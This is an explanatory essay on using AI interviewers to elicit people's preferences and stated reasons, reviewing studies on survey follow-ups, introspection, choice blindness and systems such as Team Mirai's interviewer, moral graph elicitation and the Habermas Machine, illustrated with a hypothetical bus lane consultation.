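*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) was an early study in which a language model questioned people about their preferences. The researchers called this approach generative active task elicitation, or GATE. Each of the 388 participants was asked about one of three subjects: which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 questioned some of them for five minutes, using yes-or-no questions, open questions or invented cases for them to judge. Others described their preferences in a short paragraph or labelled examples. GPT-4 then predicted how each person would judge new cases.

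The questions led to better predictions than people's own paragraphs did in six of ten comparisons. Yes-or-no questions did better on all three subjects, although the difference on the loaf of bread could have been due to chance because each method had only 20 to 30 participants per subject. People generally found answering questions no more mentally demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less so.

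Testing people on specific cases can show whether they follow the rules they state. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu". If asked why they held that rule, the participant might have given a sensible defence of it despite not following it.

GATE simply instructed the model to ask informative questions. Later systems have tried to choose questions more systematically. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) applied Bayesian statistics to the problem. In BED-LLM, the model lists possible hypotheses, discards any that conflict with earlier answers and proposes several multiple-choice questions. The program then estimates the expected information gain from each question and asks the one with the highest estimate. This raised the success rate at Twenty Questions by an average of 37.4 percentage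 points compared with telling the model to ask good questions. It also improved film recommendations.

Choudhury and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a leading model when they tested it, often failed to discard hypotheses and made guesses that contradicted earlier answers, and the problem grew worse as the conversation went on. An interviewer with this fault might ask Rosa about her own parking space ten minutes after she had explained that it was her mother's. Twenty Questions is an easy test for the method, though, because someone chooses the answer before the game begins.

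### Do follow-ups improve the answers?

Barari, Angbazo and colleagues randomly assigned about 1,800 American adults to three versions of a survey (*AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, *Survey Research Methods*, August 2026). The survey asked about the country's most important problem, the state of the economy, people's main news source and their occupation. The control group got no follow-ups. In the second group, a chatbot asked people to elaborate on an answer or make it more relevant. In the third, it put each answer into a category and asked whether the category was right. The chatbot could ask at most one follow-up per question.

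Human coders, who didn't know which group an answer came from, judged the answers about the most important problem and the economy. Requests to elaborate made these answers noticeably more specific and more likely to include an explanation, but not more relevant or complete. The follow-ups also drew out words much like those other respondents were already using, which suggests that they added detail to familiar concerns more than they uncovered new ones. That detail could still be very useful to a council, because many residents will write "parking" but far fewer will mention an 84-year-old who can only walk fifty metres.

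The chatbot followed up on at least 96% of answers to every question. Barari and colleagues think it could generally identify answers that needed more detail, but this is hard to judge because it followed up on nearly all of them. It ran on a descendant of GPT-3, which was already old when the survey took place in July 2024, so current models may well do better.

Asking people to elaborate lengthened the average survey from three minutes to six and made people two or three percentage points more likely to drop out at the first question. Those who finished rated the survey slightly worse for ease, frustration and satisfaction, by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The true drop in ratings is probably a little larger, since the people who disliked the survey most may have left before rating it. In a study by Wuttke and colleagues, respondents rated the AI interview as more engaging than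 a standard survey, yet many would have preferred the standard survey next time, especially those who had typed their answers. Spoken interviews produced about twice as many words as typed ones, but more people dropped out when the researchers required them to speak.

The most awkward result concerns the last step of the loop. The chatbot told people, for example, in Barari and colleagues' wording, "I interpreted your answer as generally being about" some topic, and asked if that was correct. People nearly always said yes. Human coders who checked a sample of the same labels were much less impressed:

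| Survey question | Chatbot's labels that respondents confirmed | Chatbot's labels that human coders accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Most important problem | 96% | 80% |
| Economy: good or bad | 96% | 91% |
| Economy: reasons | 96% | 67% |
| Main news source | 93% | 61% |
| Occupation | 92% | 78% |

Coder error may explain some of the gap, because respondents know what they meant and coders have only the text. But respondents chose "none of the above" less than 5% of the time, while coders used it for 10 to 40% of answers. Barari and colleagues reasonably conclude that many people were agreeing out of politeness or convenience, which survey researchers call acquiescence bias.

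A person's "yes" is therefore weak evidence that a summary is accurate, and it was weakest for reasons and news sources, where the coders rejected the most labels. Barari and colleagues suggest showing a list of categories with the chatbot's guess already marked, instead of asking yes or no. That might help, though people could leave the marked guess unchanged for the same reason they say yes. Rosa's interviewer asked what was wrong or missing, which makes a correction the expected response, but the experiment did not test that wording.

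### Do people answer a machine differently?

In Guven and colleagues' comparison, the AI asked more than twice as many questions per interview as the human interviewers and collected about 65% more text, although the interviews typically took about as long. The extra text came from the extra questions. Individual answers tended to be longer with a human, though that difference could have been due to chance. An earlier small experiment by Wuttke and colleagues also found answers of similar quality. Neither study used expert interviewers. Fast Company Middle East quotes the researchers Geiecke and Jaravel as conceding, in a paper on another AI interviewer, that it "never" matched "the best human experts".

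People may not be equally candid with AI and human interviewers even when the interviews are of similar quality, and most of the evidence on candour is about how comfortable people felt. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, 5 of 15 interviewees felt more comfortable or more willing to share because nobody seemed to be watching or judging them. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), 31 of 66 people reported feeling less pressure than they would with a human researcher, but the study included no human interviews for comparison.

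Less pressure can also mean less effort. One of the 15 interviewees didn't feel the need to "delve deeper" into every answer for a bot. In Guven and colleagues' study, students could skip questions, and only those talking to the AI did. Skipping may be good when a question is intrusive. But if Rosa skips the AI's question when she would have told a patient human about her mother's walking, the council loses the most useful part of her answer.

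*MimiTalk* (2025) compares AI and human interviews. Participants were franker with the AI about sensitive matters, such as academic integrity and unethical uses of AI, but gave human interviewers richer examples and more detail about bad experiences and feelings. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, likewise recommends them for topics such as money and sexuality, where people may want to impress a human. It also recommends them for studies in which follow-up questions are not central, but interviews about reasons rely on such questions.

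Frankness also depends on what people stand to gain. Melancon (2026), in *Companies are screening job candidates with AI. Does it work?*, reports on research showing that candidates behave differently when an AI interviews them, and that the AI can't tell when they exaggerate. If Rosa expects the council to act on her answers, she also has a reason to exaggerate and say that her mother can walk only twenty metres, even if she doesn't feel judged.

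Some people won't talk to a machine. OpenResearch offered its chatbot to 2,120 people, and 724 of them chose the ordinary survey. In an earlier trial on stress, about 79% accepted the chatbot, but about 21% found its expressions of sympathy at least somewhat "creepy". OpenResearch suspects that worries about privacy and changing attitudes to AI explain some of the refusals. A council that relied only on AI interviews would hear less from residents who distrust AI.

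## Whether the reasons people give are their real reasons

Rosa can answer every question honestly and still be wrong about why she opposes the bus lane. The council may want to know what caused her opinion and what would change it, but the interviewer records only the reason she gives.

Rosa may have turned against the lane because of the lost parking. Or she may have turned against it because her neighbour was angry, and thought of the parking only when the interviewer asked. The transcript would look the same either way. In the first case, two reserved bays should win her over. In the second, they might leave her as hostile as before, though they might also satisfy her, because a reason she thought of late can still come to matter to her.

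### Stockings, nightgowns and detergent

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) provides the classic evidence that people misreport the causes of their choices. In one study, 52 passers-by in a shop chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one furthest to the right almost four times as often as the one furthest to the left. Nobody mentioned position when asked to explain their choice, and virtually everyone denied that it could have mattered when the researchers asked directly. A similar study with 378 people and four different nightgowns also found that people favoured the right-hand end.

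In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did a word-association task. Those who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of students giving the expected word doubled from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers, instead saying things like "My mother uses Tide."

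Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer questions about their reasons from general ideas about what usually causes what. In one study, they had 152 students read an upsetting scene from a novel, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, yet 86% of those who had read it thought it had increased the impact. Students who had not read the description predicted much the same effect. The readers could therefore have answered from common sense, without observing their own reactions.

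On this theory, people are right about why they hold an opinion when the true cause is noticeable and plausible. Parking is a plausible cause of opposition to a bus lane, so Rosa would probably name it whether or not it caused hers.

The studies don't show how often people are wrong in ordinary life, because Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which they expected errors. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that critics of introspection have misread the stocking study, because not knowing what influenced a decision is different from being unaware of the process of deciding. That may be a good defense of introspection, but it doesn't help the council much, because the council wants to know about the influences.

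Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, present stronger evidence that people can report their real reasons. In their main experiments, people made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent or pairs of films, each described by nine attributes such as size or plot. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers estimated the same weights from their choices. The average correlation between a person's reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Many people had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations fell only slightly without them (to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52). Observers who saw all of a person's choices were less accurate than that person about how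 they had chosen, so people seem to know something about their choices that they could not have learned just by watching themselves.

The two sets of findings are compatible. Morris and colleagues asked about attributes that were on the screen, while the shoppers were influenced by something they had never considered relevant. So an interviewer can probably learn how Rosa weighs parking against a faster bus, but is less likely to learn that she dislikes the mayor or that the leaflet she read mentioned the lost parking first.

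### Reasons that are easy to put into words

People may also give the reasons that are easiest to say. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) asked 43 women at a university to rate five posters, two of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh and three humorous ones. Half first wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others wrote about their studies and career plans. Everyone then privately chose a poster to take home.

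In the control group, 20 of 21 women took a poster of a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 who had given reasons. About three weeks later, the women who had given reasons were less satisfied with their posters, on a combined measure that included whether they had hung them up and how much money they would want for them.

The women who gave reasons thought of about twice as many points for the humorous posters as against them, though the control group rated those posters below the middle of the scale. Wilson and colleagues suggest that it is easier to say what is good about a joke than what is good about a Monet. The women adopted the opinion their reasons implied, but their earlier taste returned once they had the poster at home.

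*Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) reports two earlier studies in which students who analysed their reasons agreed less with experts about strawberry jam and about which college courses to take. This is weaker evidence of harm than the poster study, because a student may reasonably like a jam that experts don't. The poster study used the women's own later satisfaction as its standard, but it was small and concerned a matter of taste. Wilson and colleagues don't expect analysing reasons to cause this problem when people judge a can opener, because the plausible reasons for liking one are mostly the real ones.

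People may judge a bus lane partly on its practical effects and partly on feelings that are hard to put into words. Rosa can easily explain that her mother needs a parking space. She might find it much harder to explain that the street would no longer feel like the one she grew up in, even if that bothers her more. Wilson and colleagues also report earlier research in which analysing reasons changed the political attitudes of people who knew little about politics, but not of people who knew a lot. An interviewer should therefore be most careful with the residents who have thought least about the plan, who also have the most to gain from follow-up questions.

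### Defending an answer one never gave

With most opinions, nobody can check the stated reason against the real one. Researchers at Lund University in Sweden got around this by secretly switching what people had chosen and asking them to explain a choice they had not made. They call the failure to notice the switch "choice blindness". In one study, people tasted jams and smelled teas, and detected no more than a third of the switches (Hall, Johansson and Tärning, 2010, *Magic at the marketplace*).

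In the first of two experiments in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018), 140 people used a tablet to rate 12 policy proposals from 0 (completely disagree) to 100 (completely agree). One proposal was to put the national government back in charge of Swedish schools. The software secretly moved two of each person's answers to the opposite side of the scale. The experimenter then went through four answers with each person, including the two that had been changed. Half of the participants only had to read out their position, while the others also had to explain it. Anyone could correct an answer by pressing a button.

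People corrected only about half of the altered answers. Those who had to explain an altered answer they had accepted gave reasons for the opposite of the view they had expressed minutes earlier. Such reasons are confabulated, meaning that the person offers them sincerely but they can't be the true explanation. A fluent and sincere explanation is therefore poor evidence that the reasons in it produced the opinion.

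The altered answers also had lasting effects. When people rated the same proposals a week later, 41% of their ratings were on the opposite side of the scale from their original answer if they had accepted an altered one, compared with 12% if the answer had not been altered. In a second experiment with 232 people, the figures were 47% and 17%. Giving reasons seemed to strengthen the effect. Across both experiments, people who had accepted an altered answer moved about 20 points towards it if they had only read it out and about 30 if they had also defended it. A week later, the shifts were about 10 and 20 points.

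The extra effect of giving reasons is less certain than the effect of the false answers. The researchers randomly assigned people to explain their answers or not, but people chose whether to accept an alteration. Those asked to explain corrected somewhat more alterations. Among all altered answers, corrected or not, giving reasons added only about three points in each experiment, which could be chance. People were more likely to correct alterations to opinions they held confidently. Rosa would surely notice if an interviewer reported that she loved the lane, but she might not notice a small error about the bus stop. This makes it risky for an interviewer to replace people's words with its own summary and then ask them to explain it.

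The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that human reasoning evolved mainly so that people could justify themselves to others and persuade them, which would explain why people defend positions so readily. On their account, people produce reasons for their own side easily and without much scrutiny, but are more demanding when they judge other people's reasons. If they are right, Rosa would treat "Why do you oppose the lane?" as a request for a justification and look for one that a reasonable listener would accept, such as parking for an elderly mother.

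The experiments above fit this theory but don't prove it, because people might instead be bad at observing their own minds. The theory differs from the illusion of explanatory depth, which is people's tendency to overestimate their understanding of how something works. For example, Rosa could fully understand how bus lanes work and still not know why she dislikes this one.

### An hour's interview and 25 dilemmas

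If interviews reveal what drives people's choices, they should help predict those choices. Su, Liu and Hu (2026) tested this with 46 adults in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*. An AI interviewer asked each person ten questions about subjects such as their fears, values and relationships, then three to five follow-up questions based on their answers, and wrote a summary. The session took about an hour. The participants also answered 25 dilemmas with no correct answer, such as how to divide money or whether to follow a rule when breaking it would do more good.

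A language model, GPT-5, then tried to predict each person's answers from different parts of the interview. The researchers compared its accuracy with two baselines: the same model with no information about the person, and the most common answer among the other participants.

| Basis for the prediction | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No information about the person | 39.2% |
| The ten main questions and answers | 39.5% |
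| The whole interview, with adaptive follow-ups | 40.0% |
| The interviewer's summary | 38.8% |
| The other participants' most common answer | 40.7% |

Chance could explain all of the differences. Of the 46 participants, 26 also answered four follow-up questions that were the same for everyone. For them, accuracy was 40.2% with the adaptive follow-ups and 39.4% with the fixed ones, a difference that could also be chance.

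Su and colleagues then looked for where the information was lost. They had another AI model audit 453 wrong predictions that GPT-5 had made from whole interviews, showing it the person's true answer each time. In 85% of cases, the auditor found nothing in the transcript that separated the person's choice from the alternatives. In the rest, GPT-5 had missed the relevant passage or drawn the wrong conclusion.

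An auditor who knows what a person chose may see clues that nobody else would, so in a second audit the model judged the transcripts without knowing the choices. It found relevant material for 52% of the 782 combinations of person and question, but an explicit statement about that kind of situation for only nine. Where it found relevant material, the option it thought the transcript favoured matched the person's choice 35% of the time, while guessing the most common answer would have been right 48% of the time. A second AI model largely agreed with these judgments, but no human checked them.

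In the interviews, people mostly talked about themselves in general terms that fitted several answers. Someone who values loyalty, for example, might report a friend or protect one. The follow-up questions did raise GPT-5's success rate at guessing people's self-reported Myers-Briggs personality type from 33% to 54%. In the researchers' terms, the interviews brought out people's traits but not the policies by which they decide.

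A sample of 46 is enough to show that a large benefit is unlikely for people and dilemmas like these. The 95% confidence interval for the whole interview, compared with no information, runs from about 2 percentage points worse to 4 points better, or one more correct answer in 25. The study can't rule out a smaller benefit, and its results don't extend to the general public, since 36 of the participants were between 20 and 30.

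Answers to the dilemmas may also have been hard for anyone to predict. Five pairs of questions posed the same trade-off in different forms, and participants took the same side in only 33% of pairs. Some options had no counterpart in the other question, so the true consistency may be higher. Nobody answered the same dilemmas twice, which would have shown how stable their answers were. Su and colleagues note that earlier simulations, built from two-hour AI interviews with about 1,000 people, were much better at reproducing answers to ordinary survey questions.

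The result is even weaker evidence about interviews on a particular plan, because the interviewer asked about people's lives and the model then had to predict what they would do in situations the interview never mentioned. Rosa's interviewer asked about the bus lane itself, including what she would think if other drivers kept using the reserved bays. In the GATE experiments, GPT-4 asked people about the same kind of case that it later had to predict, and its questions often helped. Su and colleagues likewise recommend short scenarios that closely resemble the decision. Their four fixed questions were slightly closer to this, asking for instance about a time when someone had broken their own rule, but they didn't raise accuracy.

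### Does a reason have to be a cause?

A defender of AI interviewers could reply that none of this matters much, because the council asked Rosa what could be said against the lane, not how she came to oppose it. Her mother can walk only about fifty metres, and that is true whatever first turned Rosa against the plan.

The philosopher Robert Brandom treats an assertion as a commitment to defend a claim and accept what follows from it. If Rosa says she opposes the lane because of the parking, and the council supplies the bays, other residents can fairly expect her to drop the objection or give another, even if parking played no part in forming her opinion.

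This reply works in a debate. Whether the lane would strand people who can't walk far depends on the street and the people in it, so residents can check Rosa's claim without knowing her motives. If Mercier and Sperber are right, residents will also examine her reason more critically than she did.

It also works for drafting a proposal. Two reserved bays may be a good idea even if they never win Rosa's vote, because other residents may need them. The council can show her the revised plan and ask what she thinks, but the poster study suggests waiting a few weeks first, because the opinion she formed while explaining herself may fade.

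But somebody has to hold a person to a commitment. In a private interview, Rosa may think she is only talking the plan over, and it would be unfair to quote her first thoughts against her later. The council could tell her beforehand that it will publish her reasons, but then she would lose the privacy that lets her speak freely.

The reply fails when the council wants to predict what people will do. Suppose 300 opponents of the lane mention parking, and the council predicts that a revised plan with parking bays will win them over. If many of them were really following angry neighbours, or disliked the mayor, they may vote no again. Somebody could accuse them of inconsistency, but the prediction would still be wrong. To test whether the revised plan would change their minds, the council could describe it to a random half of the opponents and the original plan to the rest, then compare support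 for the lane in the two halves.

Relying on people's stated reasons fails most clearly when a model stands in for a person, because the model has only what the person has already said, and people can abandon a commitment when they see where it leads. Su and colleagues advise against letting agents built from interviews make value-laden choices without checking with the person. For example, Rosa told her interviewer that her mother might use the bus again if the stop stayed where it was. If the council proposes moving the stop fifty metres down the road, a model could use her interview to argue for either vote, so the council would have to ask her.

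## From many people's reasons to one decision

Suppose the town council interviews 10,000 residents about the bus lane and receives 10,000 records like Rosa's. It still has to build the lane, change it or drop it, and the records conflict, as Rosa's and Henrik's do. Counting how many people give each reason won't settle the matter, since the majorities on separate reasons can contradict the majority on the decision, as they did with the three councillors. Someone still has to weigh the reasons against one another. Existing systems go about this in four ways:

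| What comes out | Example | Who or what weighs the reasons |
|---|---|---|
| A summary | Team Mirai's AI Interview | The politician who reads it |
| A map of which values people consider wiser | Moral graph elicitation | Participants, by voting on pairs of values |
| A common statement | The Habermas Machine | A simulated election, then a real one |
| Recordings of other people's reasons | Two experiments led from MIT | Each listener |

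### A summary for the person who decides

Takahiro Anno, a software engineer, founded the Japanese party Team Mirai in 2025 and leads it. Schneier and Sanders (2026) describe the party's AI Interview tool in *Rewiring Democracy Now*. The party sets up the interviewer for a topic and posts a link on social media. By 7 December 2025, the tool's dashboard showed more than 8,200 interviews on about fifteen topics, totalling about 5,000 hours. They averaged 37 minutes, although most were short. Either a minority of people talked for a very long time, or the dashboard also counts time when nobody was typing.

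Nearly a third of the time was spent on a bill to cut seats in the Diet, Japan's parliament. In one forty-minute session, a supporter of the cut gave about two dozen answers. The interviewer asked whether the Diet should shrink, and then why a smaller Diet would be closer to the popular will. It also asked what the person would think if the cut affected only the seats that parties win in proportion to their votes. The person didn't want to discuss the details of the electoral system. They said the Diet had to show it could reform itself, and that everyone would understand a cut in its own size.

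The exchange suggests that another visible reform might have satisfied this person just as well, which is useful for a politician who dislikes the bill to know.

A language model condensed more than 36,000 messages from this consultation into thirteen findings, with dozens of citations to individual interviews. The party publishes anonymized interviews, so readers can check the originals. Anno told Schneier and Sanders that he doesn't use such tools to count votes, because the participants are self-selected and the AI may summarize what they said incompletely or with a slant. He uses them to learn about views he might otherwise miss. This is close to the compass role that Revel and Pénigaud recommend, and Anno alone decides how to weigh the views.

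The party's manifesto shows more clearly what happens to people's suggestions, because the party records which ones it accepts. When Anno ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024, he put his manifesto on GitHub, a website where programmers propose changes to one another's files. He accepted 87 changes, some of them technical corrections. One user proposed public funding for vaccinating pregnant women against RSV, a virus dangerous to babies, and the proposal was in the manifesto a day later.

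The team then built a chatbot called Idobata, which turns a conversation into a proposed change. Schneier and Sanders report that version 1.0 of Team Mirai's manifesto attracted about 9,700 proposals, 98% of them through the chatbot, and that the party accepted 348, including 190 from the chatbot. The party therefore accepted about 2% of the chatbot's proposals but 158 of the roughly 200 that people submitted directly. Schneier and Sanders don't explain the gap. People who can edit a file on GitHub may make more usable suggestions, or they may be closer to the party.

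*Japan's Team Mirai Uses Tech to Bolster Democracy, Not Undermine It* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) reports that Team Mirai collected more than 38,000 questions and 6,000 suggestions before the February 2026 lower house election. The major parties were promising to cut the national sales tax. Team Mirai reviewed dozens of public suggestions and decided to keep the tax as it was, while offering families a tax credit and lowering social insurance contributions. It won eleven seats, its first in that house. The governing Liberal Democratic Party has since agreed to use two of Team Mirai's tools, one that explains bills and one that makes party finances public, but not the interviewer.

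The size of the Diet came up again in October 2026, when negotiators from three larger parties agreed on a plan to remove 31 proportional seats. According to J-CAST ニュース's *「新人や新しい政党が出てきにくくなる」安野貴博氏、比例31削減に反対* (2026), Anno announced that Team Mirai had opposed the plan and warned that the cut would make it harder for newcomers and new parties to emerge. The interviewer had asked about this kind of cut. But Team Mirai won its eleven seats through proportional representation, so it had a strong reason to oppose the plan whatever people had told the interviewer. An outsider can check the thirteen findings against the published interviews, but can't check whether the findings influenced Anno.

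A planned Hungarian platform called Közhang would give part of the job to independent experts, who have less at stake. *Nemzeti konzultáció helyett az AI alakíthatja majd a közös álláspontot* (Frank, 2026) describes the plan, which a government commissioner announced in August 2026. Participants would read background material and give their views, and the system would look for patterns in them. The experts would then interpret the results, which the platform would publish before sending any proposals to decision-makers. The data scientist Levente Szabados told Frank that nobody outside the project yet knew exactly how it would work, though he thought it would probably use AI. He also warned that slanted background material could undermine the whole process.

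### Voting on which value is wiser

Moral graph elicitation replaces the politician's judgment with a procedure. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman designed it to find out which values a chatbot should follow when people ask it difficult questions (*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, 2024). They define a value as a criterion that someone uses in making choices and cares about for its own sake. If you are choosing a restaurant where you can reconnect with a close friend, you need one that is open and intimate enough for a real conversation, but only the intimacy reflects a value.

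The procedure has five steps:

1. The participant picks a situation and explains what a chatbot should consider in its reply. In one of them, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do.
2. An AI interviewer asks what the participant pays attention to in similar choices. If the answer is a slogan or a rule, it asks what good thing the rule protects. It can also ask for a personal story or a role model.
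3. The model writes a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. The participant edits the card until it seems right.
4. The model writes stories about imaginary people who used to follow one participant's value and now follow another's. Each participant reads three stories and judges whether the person in each has become wiser.
5. If most participants who judge a pair say yes, the researchers draw an arrow from the old value to the new one. The values and arrows together make up the moral graph.

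In one story, a parent shifts focus from inspiring discipline in a child to sparking the child's curiosity. Here, a "wiser" value is one that makes the old value unnecessary, either by clarifying what was important about it or by balancing it with other concerns.

To pick the winning values, the researchers used PageRank, a method that Google's founders invented for ranking web pages. Each value gets credit from the values that point to it, and more credit if those values themselves score highly. In a simplified form, the score of a value $v$ is

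$$r(v)=1+0.85\sum_{u\to v}\frac{r(u)}{n(u)}$$

The sum covers every value $u$ with an arrow to $v$, and $n(u)$ is the number of arrows that leave $u$. Suppose participants in the bus lane consultation judge that "make sure frail people can reach a car" is wiser than "save every parking space", "keep traffic moving" and "spend as little as possible". They also judge that "let frail people get about on their own" is wiser than making sure they can reach a car. The three values that nothing points to score 1 each. Reaching a car scores 1 + 0.85 × 3 = 3.55, and getting about independently scores 1 + 0.85 × 3.55 ≈ 4.02. Getting about independently ranks first, even though it has one incoming arrow and reaching a car has three, because its arrow comes from the value judged wiser than the other three. This assumes that participants would also judge it wiser than those three, although nobody compared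 them directly.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried the procedure on 500 Americans, recruited to match the population in age, sex and political affiliation. It took a median of 15 minutes and produced 85 values and 100 arrows. Nearly everyone (97%) arrived at a values card, even people who had started with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder". About 89% felt that the process represented them well. The researchers also showed people where their value had ended up, along with one value that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89% thought their value's position was fair.

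*OpenAI x DFT*, from the researchers' organisation, the Meaning Alignment Institute, gives more detail about that earlier count. Of the 71 possible arrows with enough votes to consider, the researchers dropped only two because people disagreed about the direction. About 71% of participants said the process had clarified their thinking, but no chatbot yet used their values, so they were judging only the process. The Institute expects satisfaction to fall once a moral graph has consequences that some people dislike.

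Klingefjord and colleagues present the moral graph as an alternative to voting, which they think pulls results towards average opinion and away from people who know more. In one example, the most common value among participants who said they had had or considered an abortion was "Informed Autonomy". As more people's judgments came in, this value rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly when the researchers counted direct votes. The example is only suggestive, because it covers one value in one situation, and that value came from only about 13 of 60 conversations with these participants.

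The procedure also uses voting. A majority decides each arrow, and PageRank combines the arrows by a fixed rule. It differs from a ballot mainly because people vote on whether one value improves on another, and they read a kind of argument first. But a language model writes that argument, and the researchers instructed it to make the change look like a gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. A simple check would be to show other participants the same change in reverse. If most of them also thought the person had become wiser, the arrow would reflect the storytelling more than the values.

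Majority votes on pairs can also form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The trial produced one small cycle, and the researchers ignored the results that formed it. They expect more cycles in conflicts over power, where one side can gain only if the other loses. For those cases, they suggest building separate chatbots or choosing by another method, such as voting.

This approach works better for choosing a chatbot's principles than for deciding on a bus lane. Rosa's card would probably be about her mother's independence and would leave out the two reserved bays, because they are only a means to an end. The council would then lose the amendment that might have won her over. Henrik could agree that independence is the wisest value in the graph and still want the lane to reach the junction.

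### A statement that everyone might accept

The Habermas Machine produces a text for a group to agree on. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, who described it in *Science* in 2024, named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Up to five people each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafts possible group statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose the most promising drafts. The participants rank these drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system uses the criticisms to draft new versions for a second vote.

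The simulated election can find a compromise that few people would have put first. Suppose five residents write about the bus lane, and the system drafts three statements: build the lane as planned (A), build it with permit-holder bays (B), or don't build it (C). It predicts that two residents would rank them A, B, C; two would rank them C, B, A; and one would rank them B, A, C. Only one resident puts B first, but three of the five prefer B to A and three prefer B to C, so B wins.

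In the experiments, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards. Most of the system's success came from the simulated election rather than the drafting.

The Habermas Machine asks no follow-up questions, so if Henrik writes only that the lane is too short to help, it has to predict what he would think of a draft about reserved bays. An AI interviewer is meant to find out why people disagree, while the Habermas Machine is meant to write a statement they will endorse, which can be easier if the statement leaves out the disputed reasons. Almost everyone in town could accept a statement that buses should improve while the council respects residents' needs, but it wouldn't help the council decide anything. The statements in the experiments had more substance, but a group of five is much easier to satisfy than a town.

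Henrik Skaug Sætra, a researcher in the ethics of technology, argues in *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM) that this isn't deliberation, because participants never meet. He thinks much of deliberation's democratic value comes from friction between people who disagree, which shows them what the others care about. On a broader definition, under which weighing reasons alone is enough, people who read a group statement and rethink their view are deliberating a little. But Sætra also objects, whichever definition is used, that the researchers measured agreement and endorsement without measuring whether participants came to respect, trust or empathise with one another. People might accept a statement and still dislike their opponents as much as before.

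Sætra also worries that participants may examine the machine's statements less carefully because they tend to see them as less biased than human ones. The round of criticism partly addresses this, because everyone is asked to look for faults. It works less well when a statement omits something that nobody in the group would miss, such as an outsider's concern.

### Hearing the people on the other side

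A council can also let residents hear one another's reasons and then decide by an ordinary vote. Hearing the reasons may not change the result, but it could affect whether the losing side accepts it as legitimate. Political scientists call this acceptance "losers' consent."

In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) tested this with 181 people in the United States. About half had a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI about their lives, work and policy views. At least a week later, everyone voted on three proposals, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. Half of each group then explored a map of interviewees, arranged by how strongly a language model predicted they would support the proposal. They had to open the profiles of three interviewees, with low, medium and high predicted support, and could hear clips of those people describing their experiences.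 The other half went straight from the vote to the result. The researchers arranged for every decision to go against the participant.

Among people who had not given an interview, those who saw the map trusted the decisions 0.71 standard deviations more than those who didn't. They also said they understood the decisions better (0.77) and had learned more about the topics (0.93). They were somewhat more willing to abide by the decisions (0.34), though that result could more easily be due to chance. Their support for the policies themselves didn't detectably change, so they seem to have become more accepting of the decisions without agreeing with them more.

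The map did much less for people who had given an interview, with estimated gains of only 0.18 in trust and 0.21 in learning. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested in the process and so reacted worse when they lost. Each of the four groups had fewer than 50 people, so the size of this difference is very uncertain. But the difference matters to a council, which would have to interview residents before it could play their reasons to one another. The interview itself did make people feel more heard, by about half a standard deviation.

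The experiment also can't show that the reasons caused the increase in people's trust. The map displayed both the clips and the spread of support, and one participant particularly valued being able to see how people had voted. Perhaps a bar chart alone would have produced most of the increase. But another participant rejected the size of the majority as an explanation, saying "That's not a reason."

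A smaller experiment separates the effect of hearing people's reasons from the effect of seeing their predicted support. In *Agora*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) asked 44 university students to write policies on the minimum wage and on hiring domestic workers before foreign ones. The students tried to win as much support as possible from 90 people whom an AI had already interviewed. Each time a student revised a policy, a language model predicted each interviewee's support for the new version, and the student could see how the predicted support changed. Only students in the treatment group could also click on an interviewee and hear a 60-to-90-second recording, in that person's own voice, that explained the prediction.

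Students who could hear the reasons reported more interest, better problem-solving and more weighing of alternatives. A language model that graded the policies also rated theirs higher, especially for being specific. Students who saw only the levels of support tended to write vague policies that pleased many people, a possible risk in any system that rewards endorsement.

These results are preliminary. The students rated their own learning, and Fulay and colleagues were still checking the model's grades against human ones. The treatment group also had a more engaging program, which could explain some of the difference in interest. The model only predicted the interviewees' support for the students' revisions, and nobody asked the interviewees themselves. It had correctly predicted their earlier answers 82% of the time, but those answers concerned the original proposals. If a student added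 an exemption for poorer states, any rise in support was a prediction about people who might never have thought of such an exemption.

### How common is a reason?

These systems all discard most of what people say. Beth Simone Noveck, who works on public engagement, calls this compression in Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem*, and points out that whoever summarises thousands of comments also determines what a government never learns. A summary can be wrong about an individual, as when Rosa's interviewer thought she was defending parking in general. It can also describe each reason correctly but be wrong about how many people gave it. Researchers at Ohio State found that a model's summary incorrectly ranked people's reasons by how common they were.

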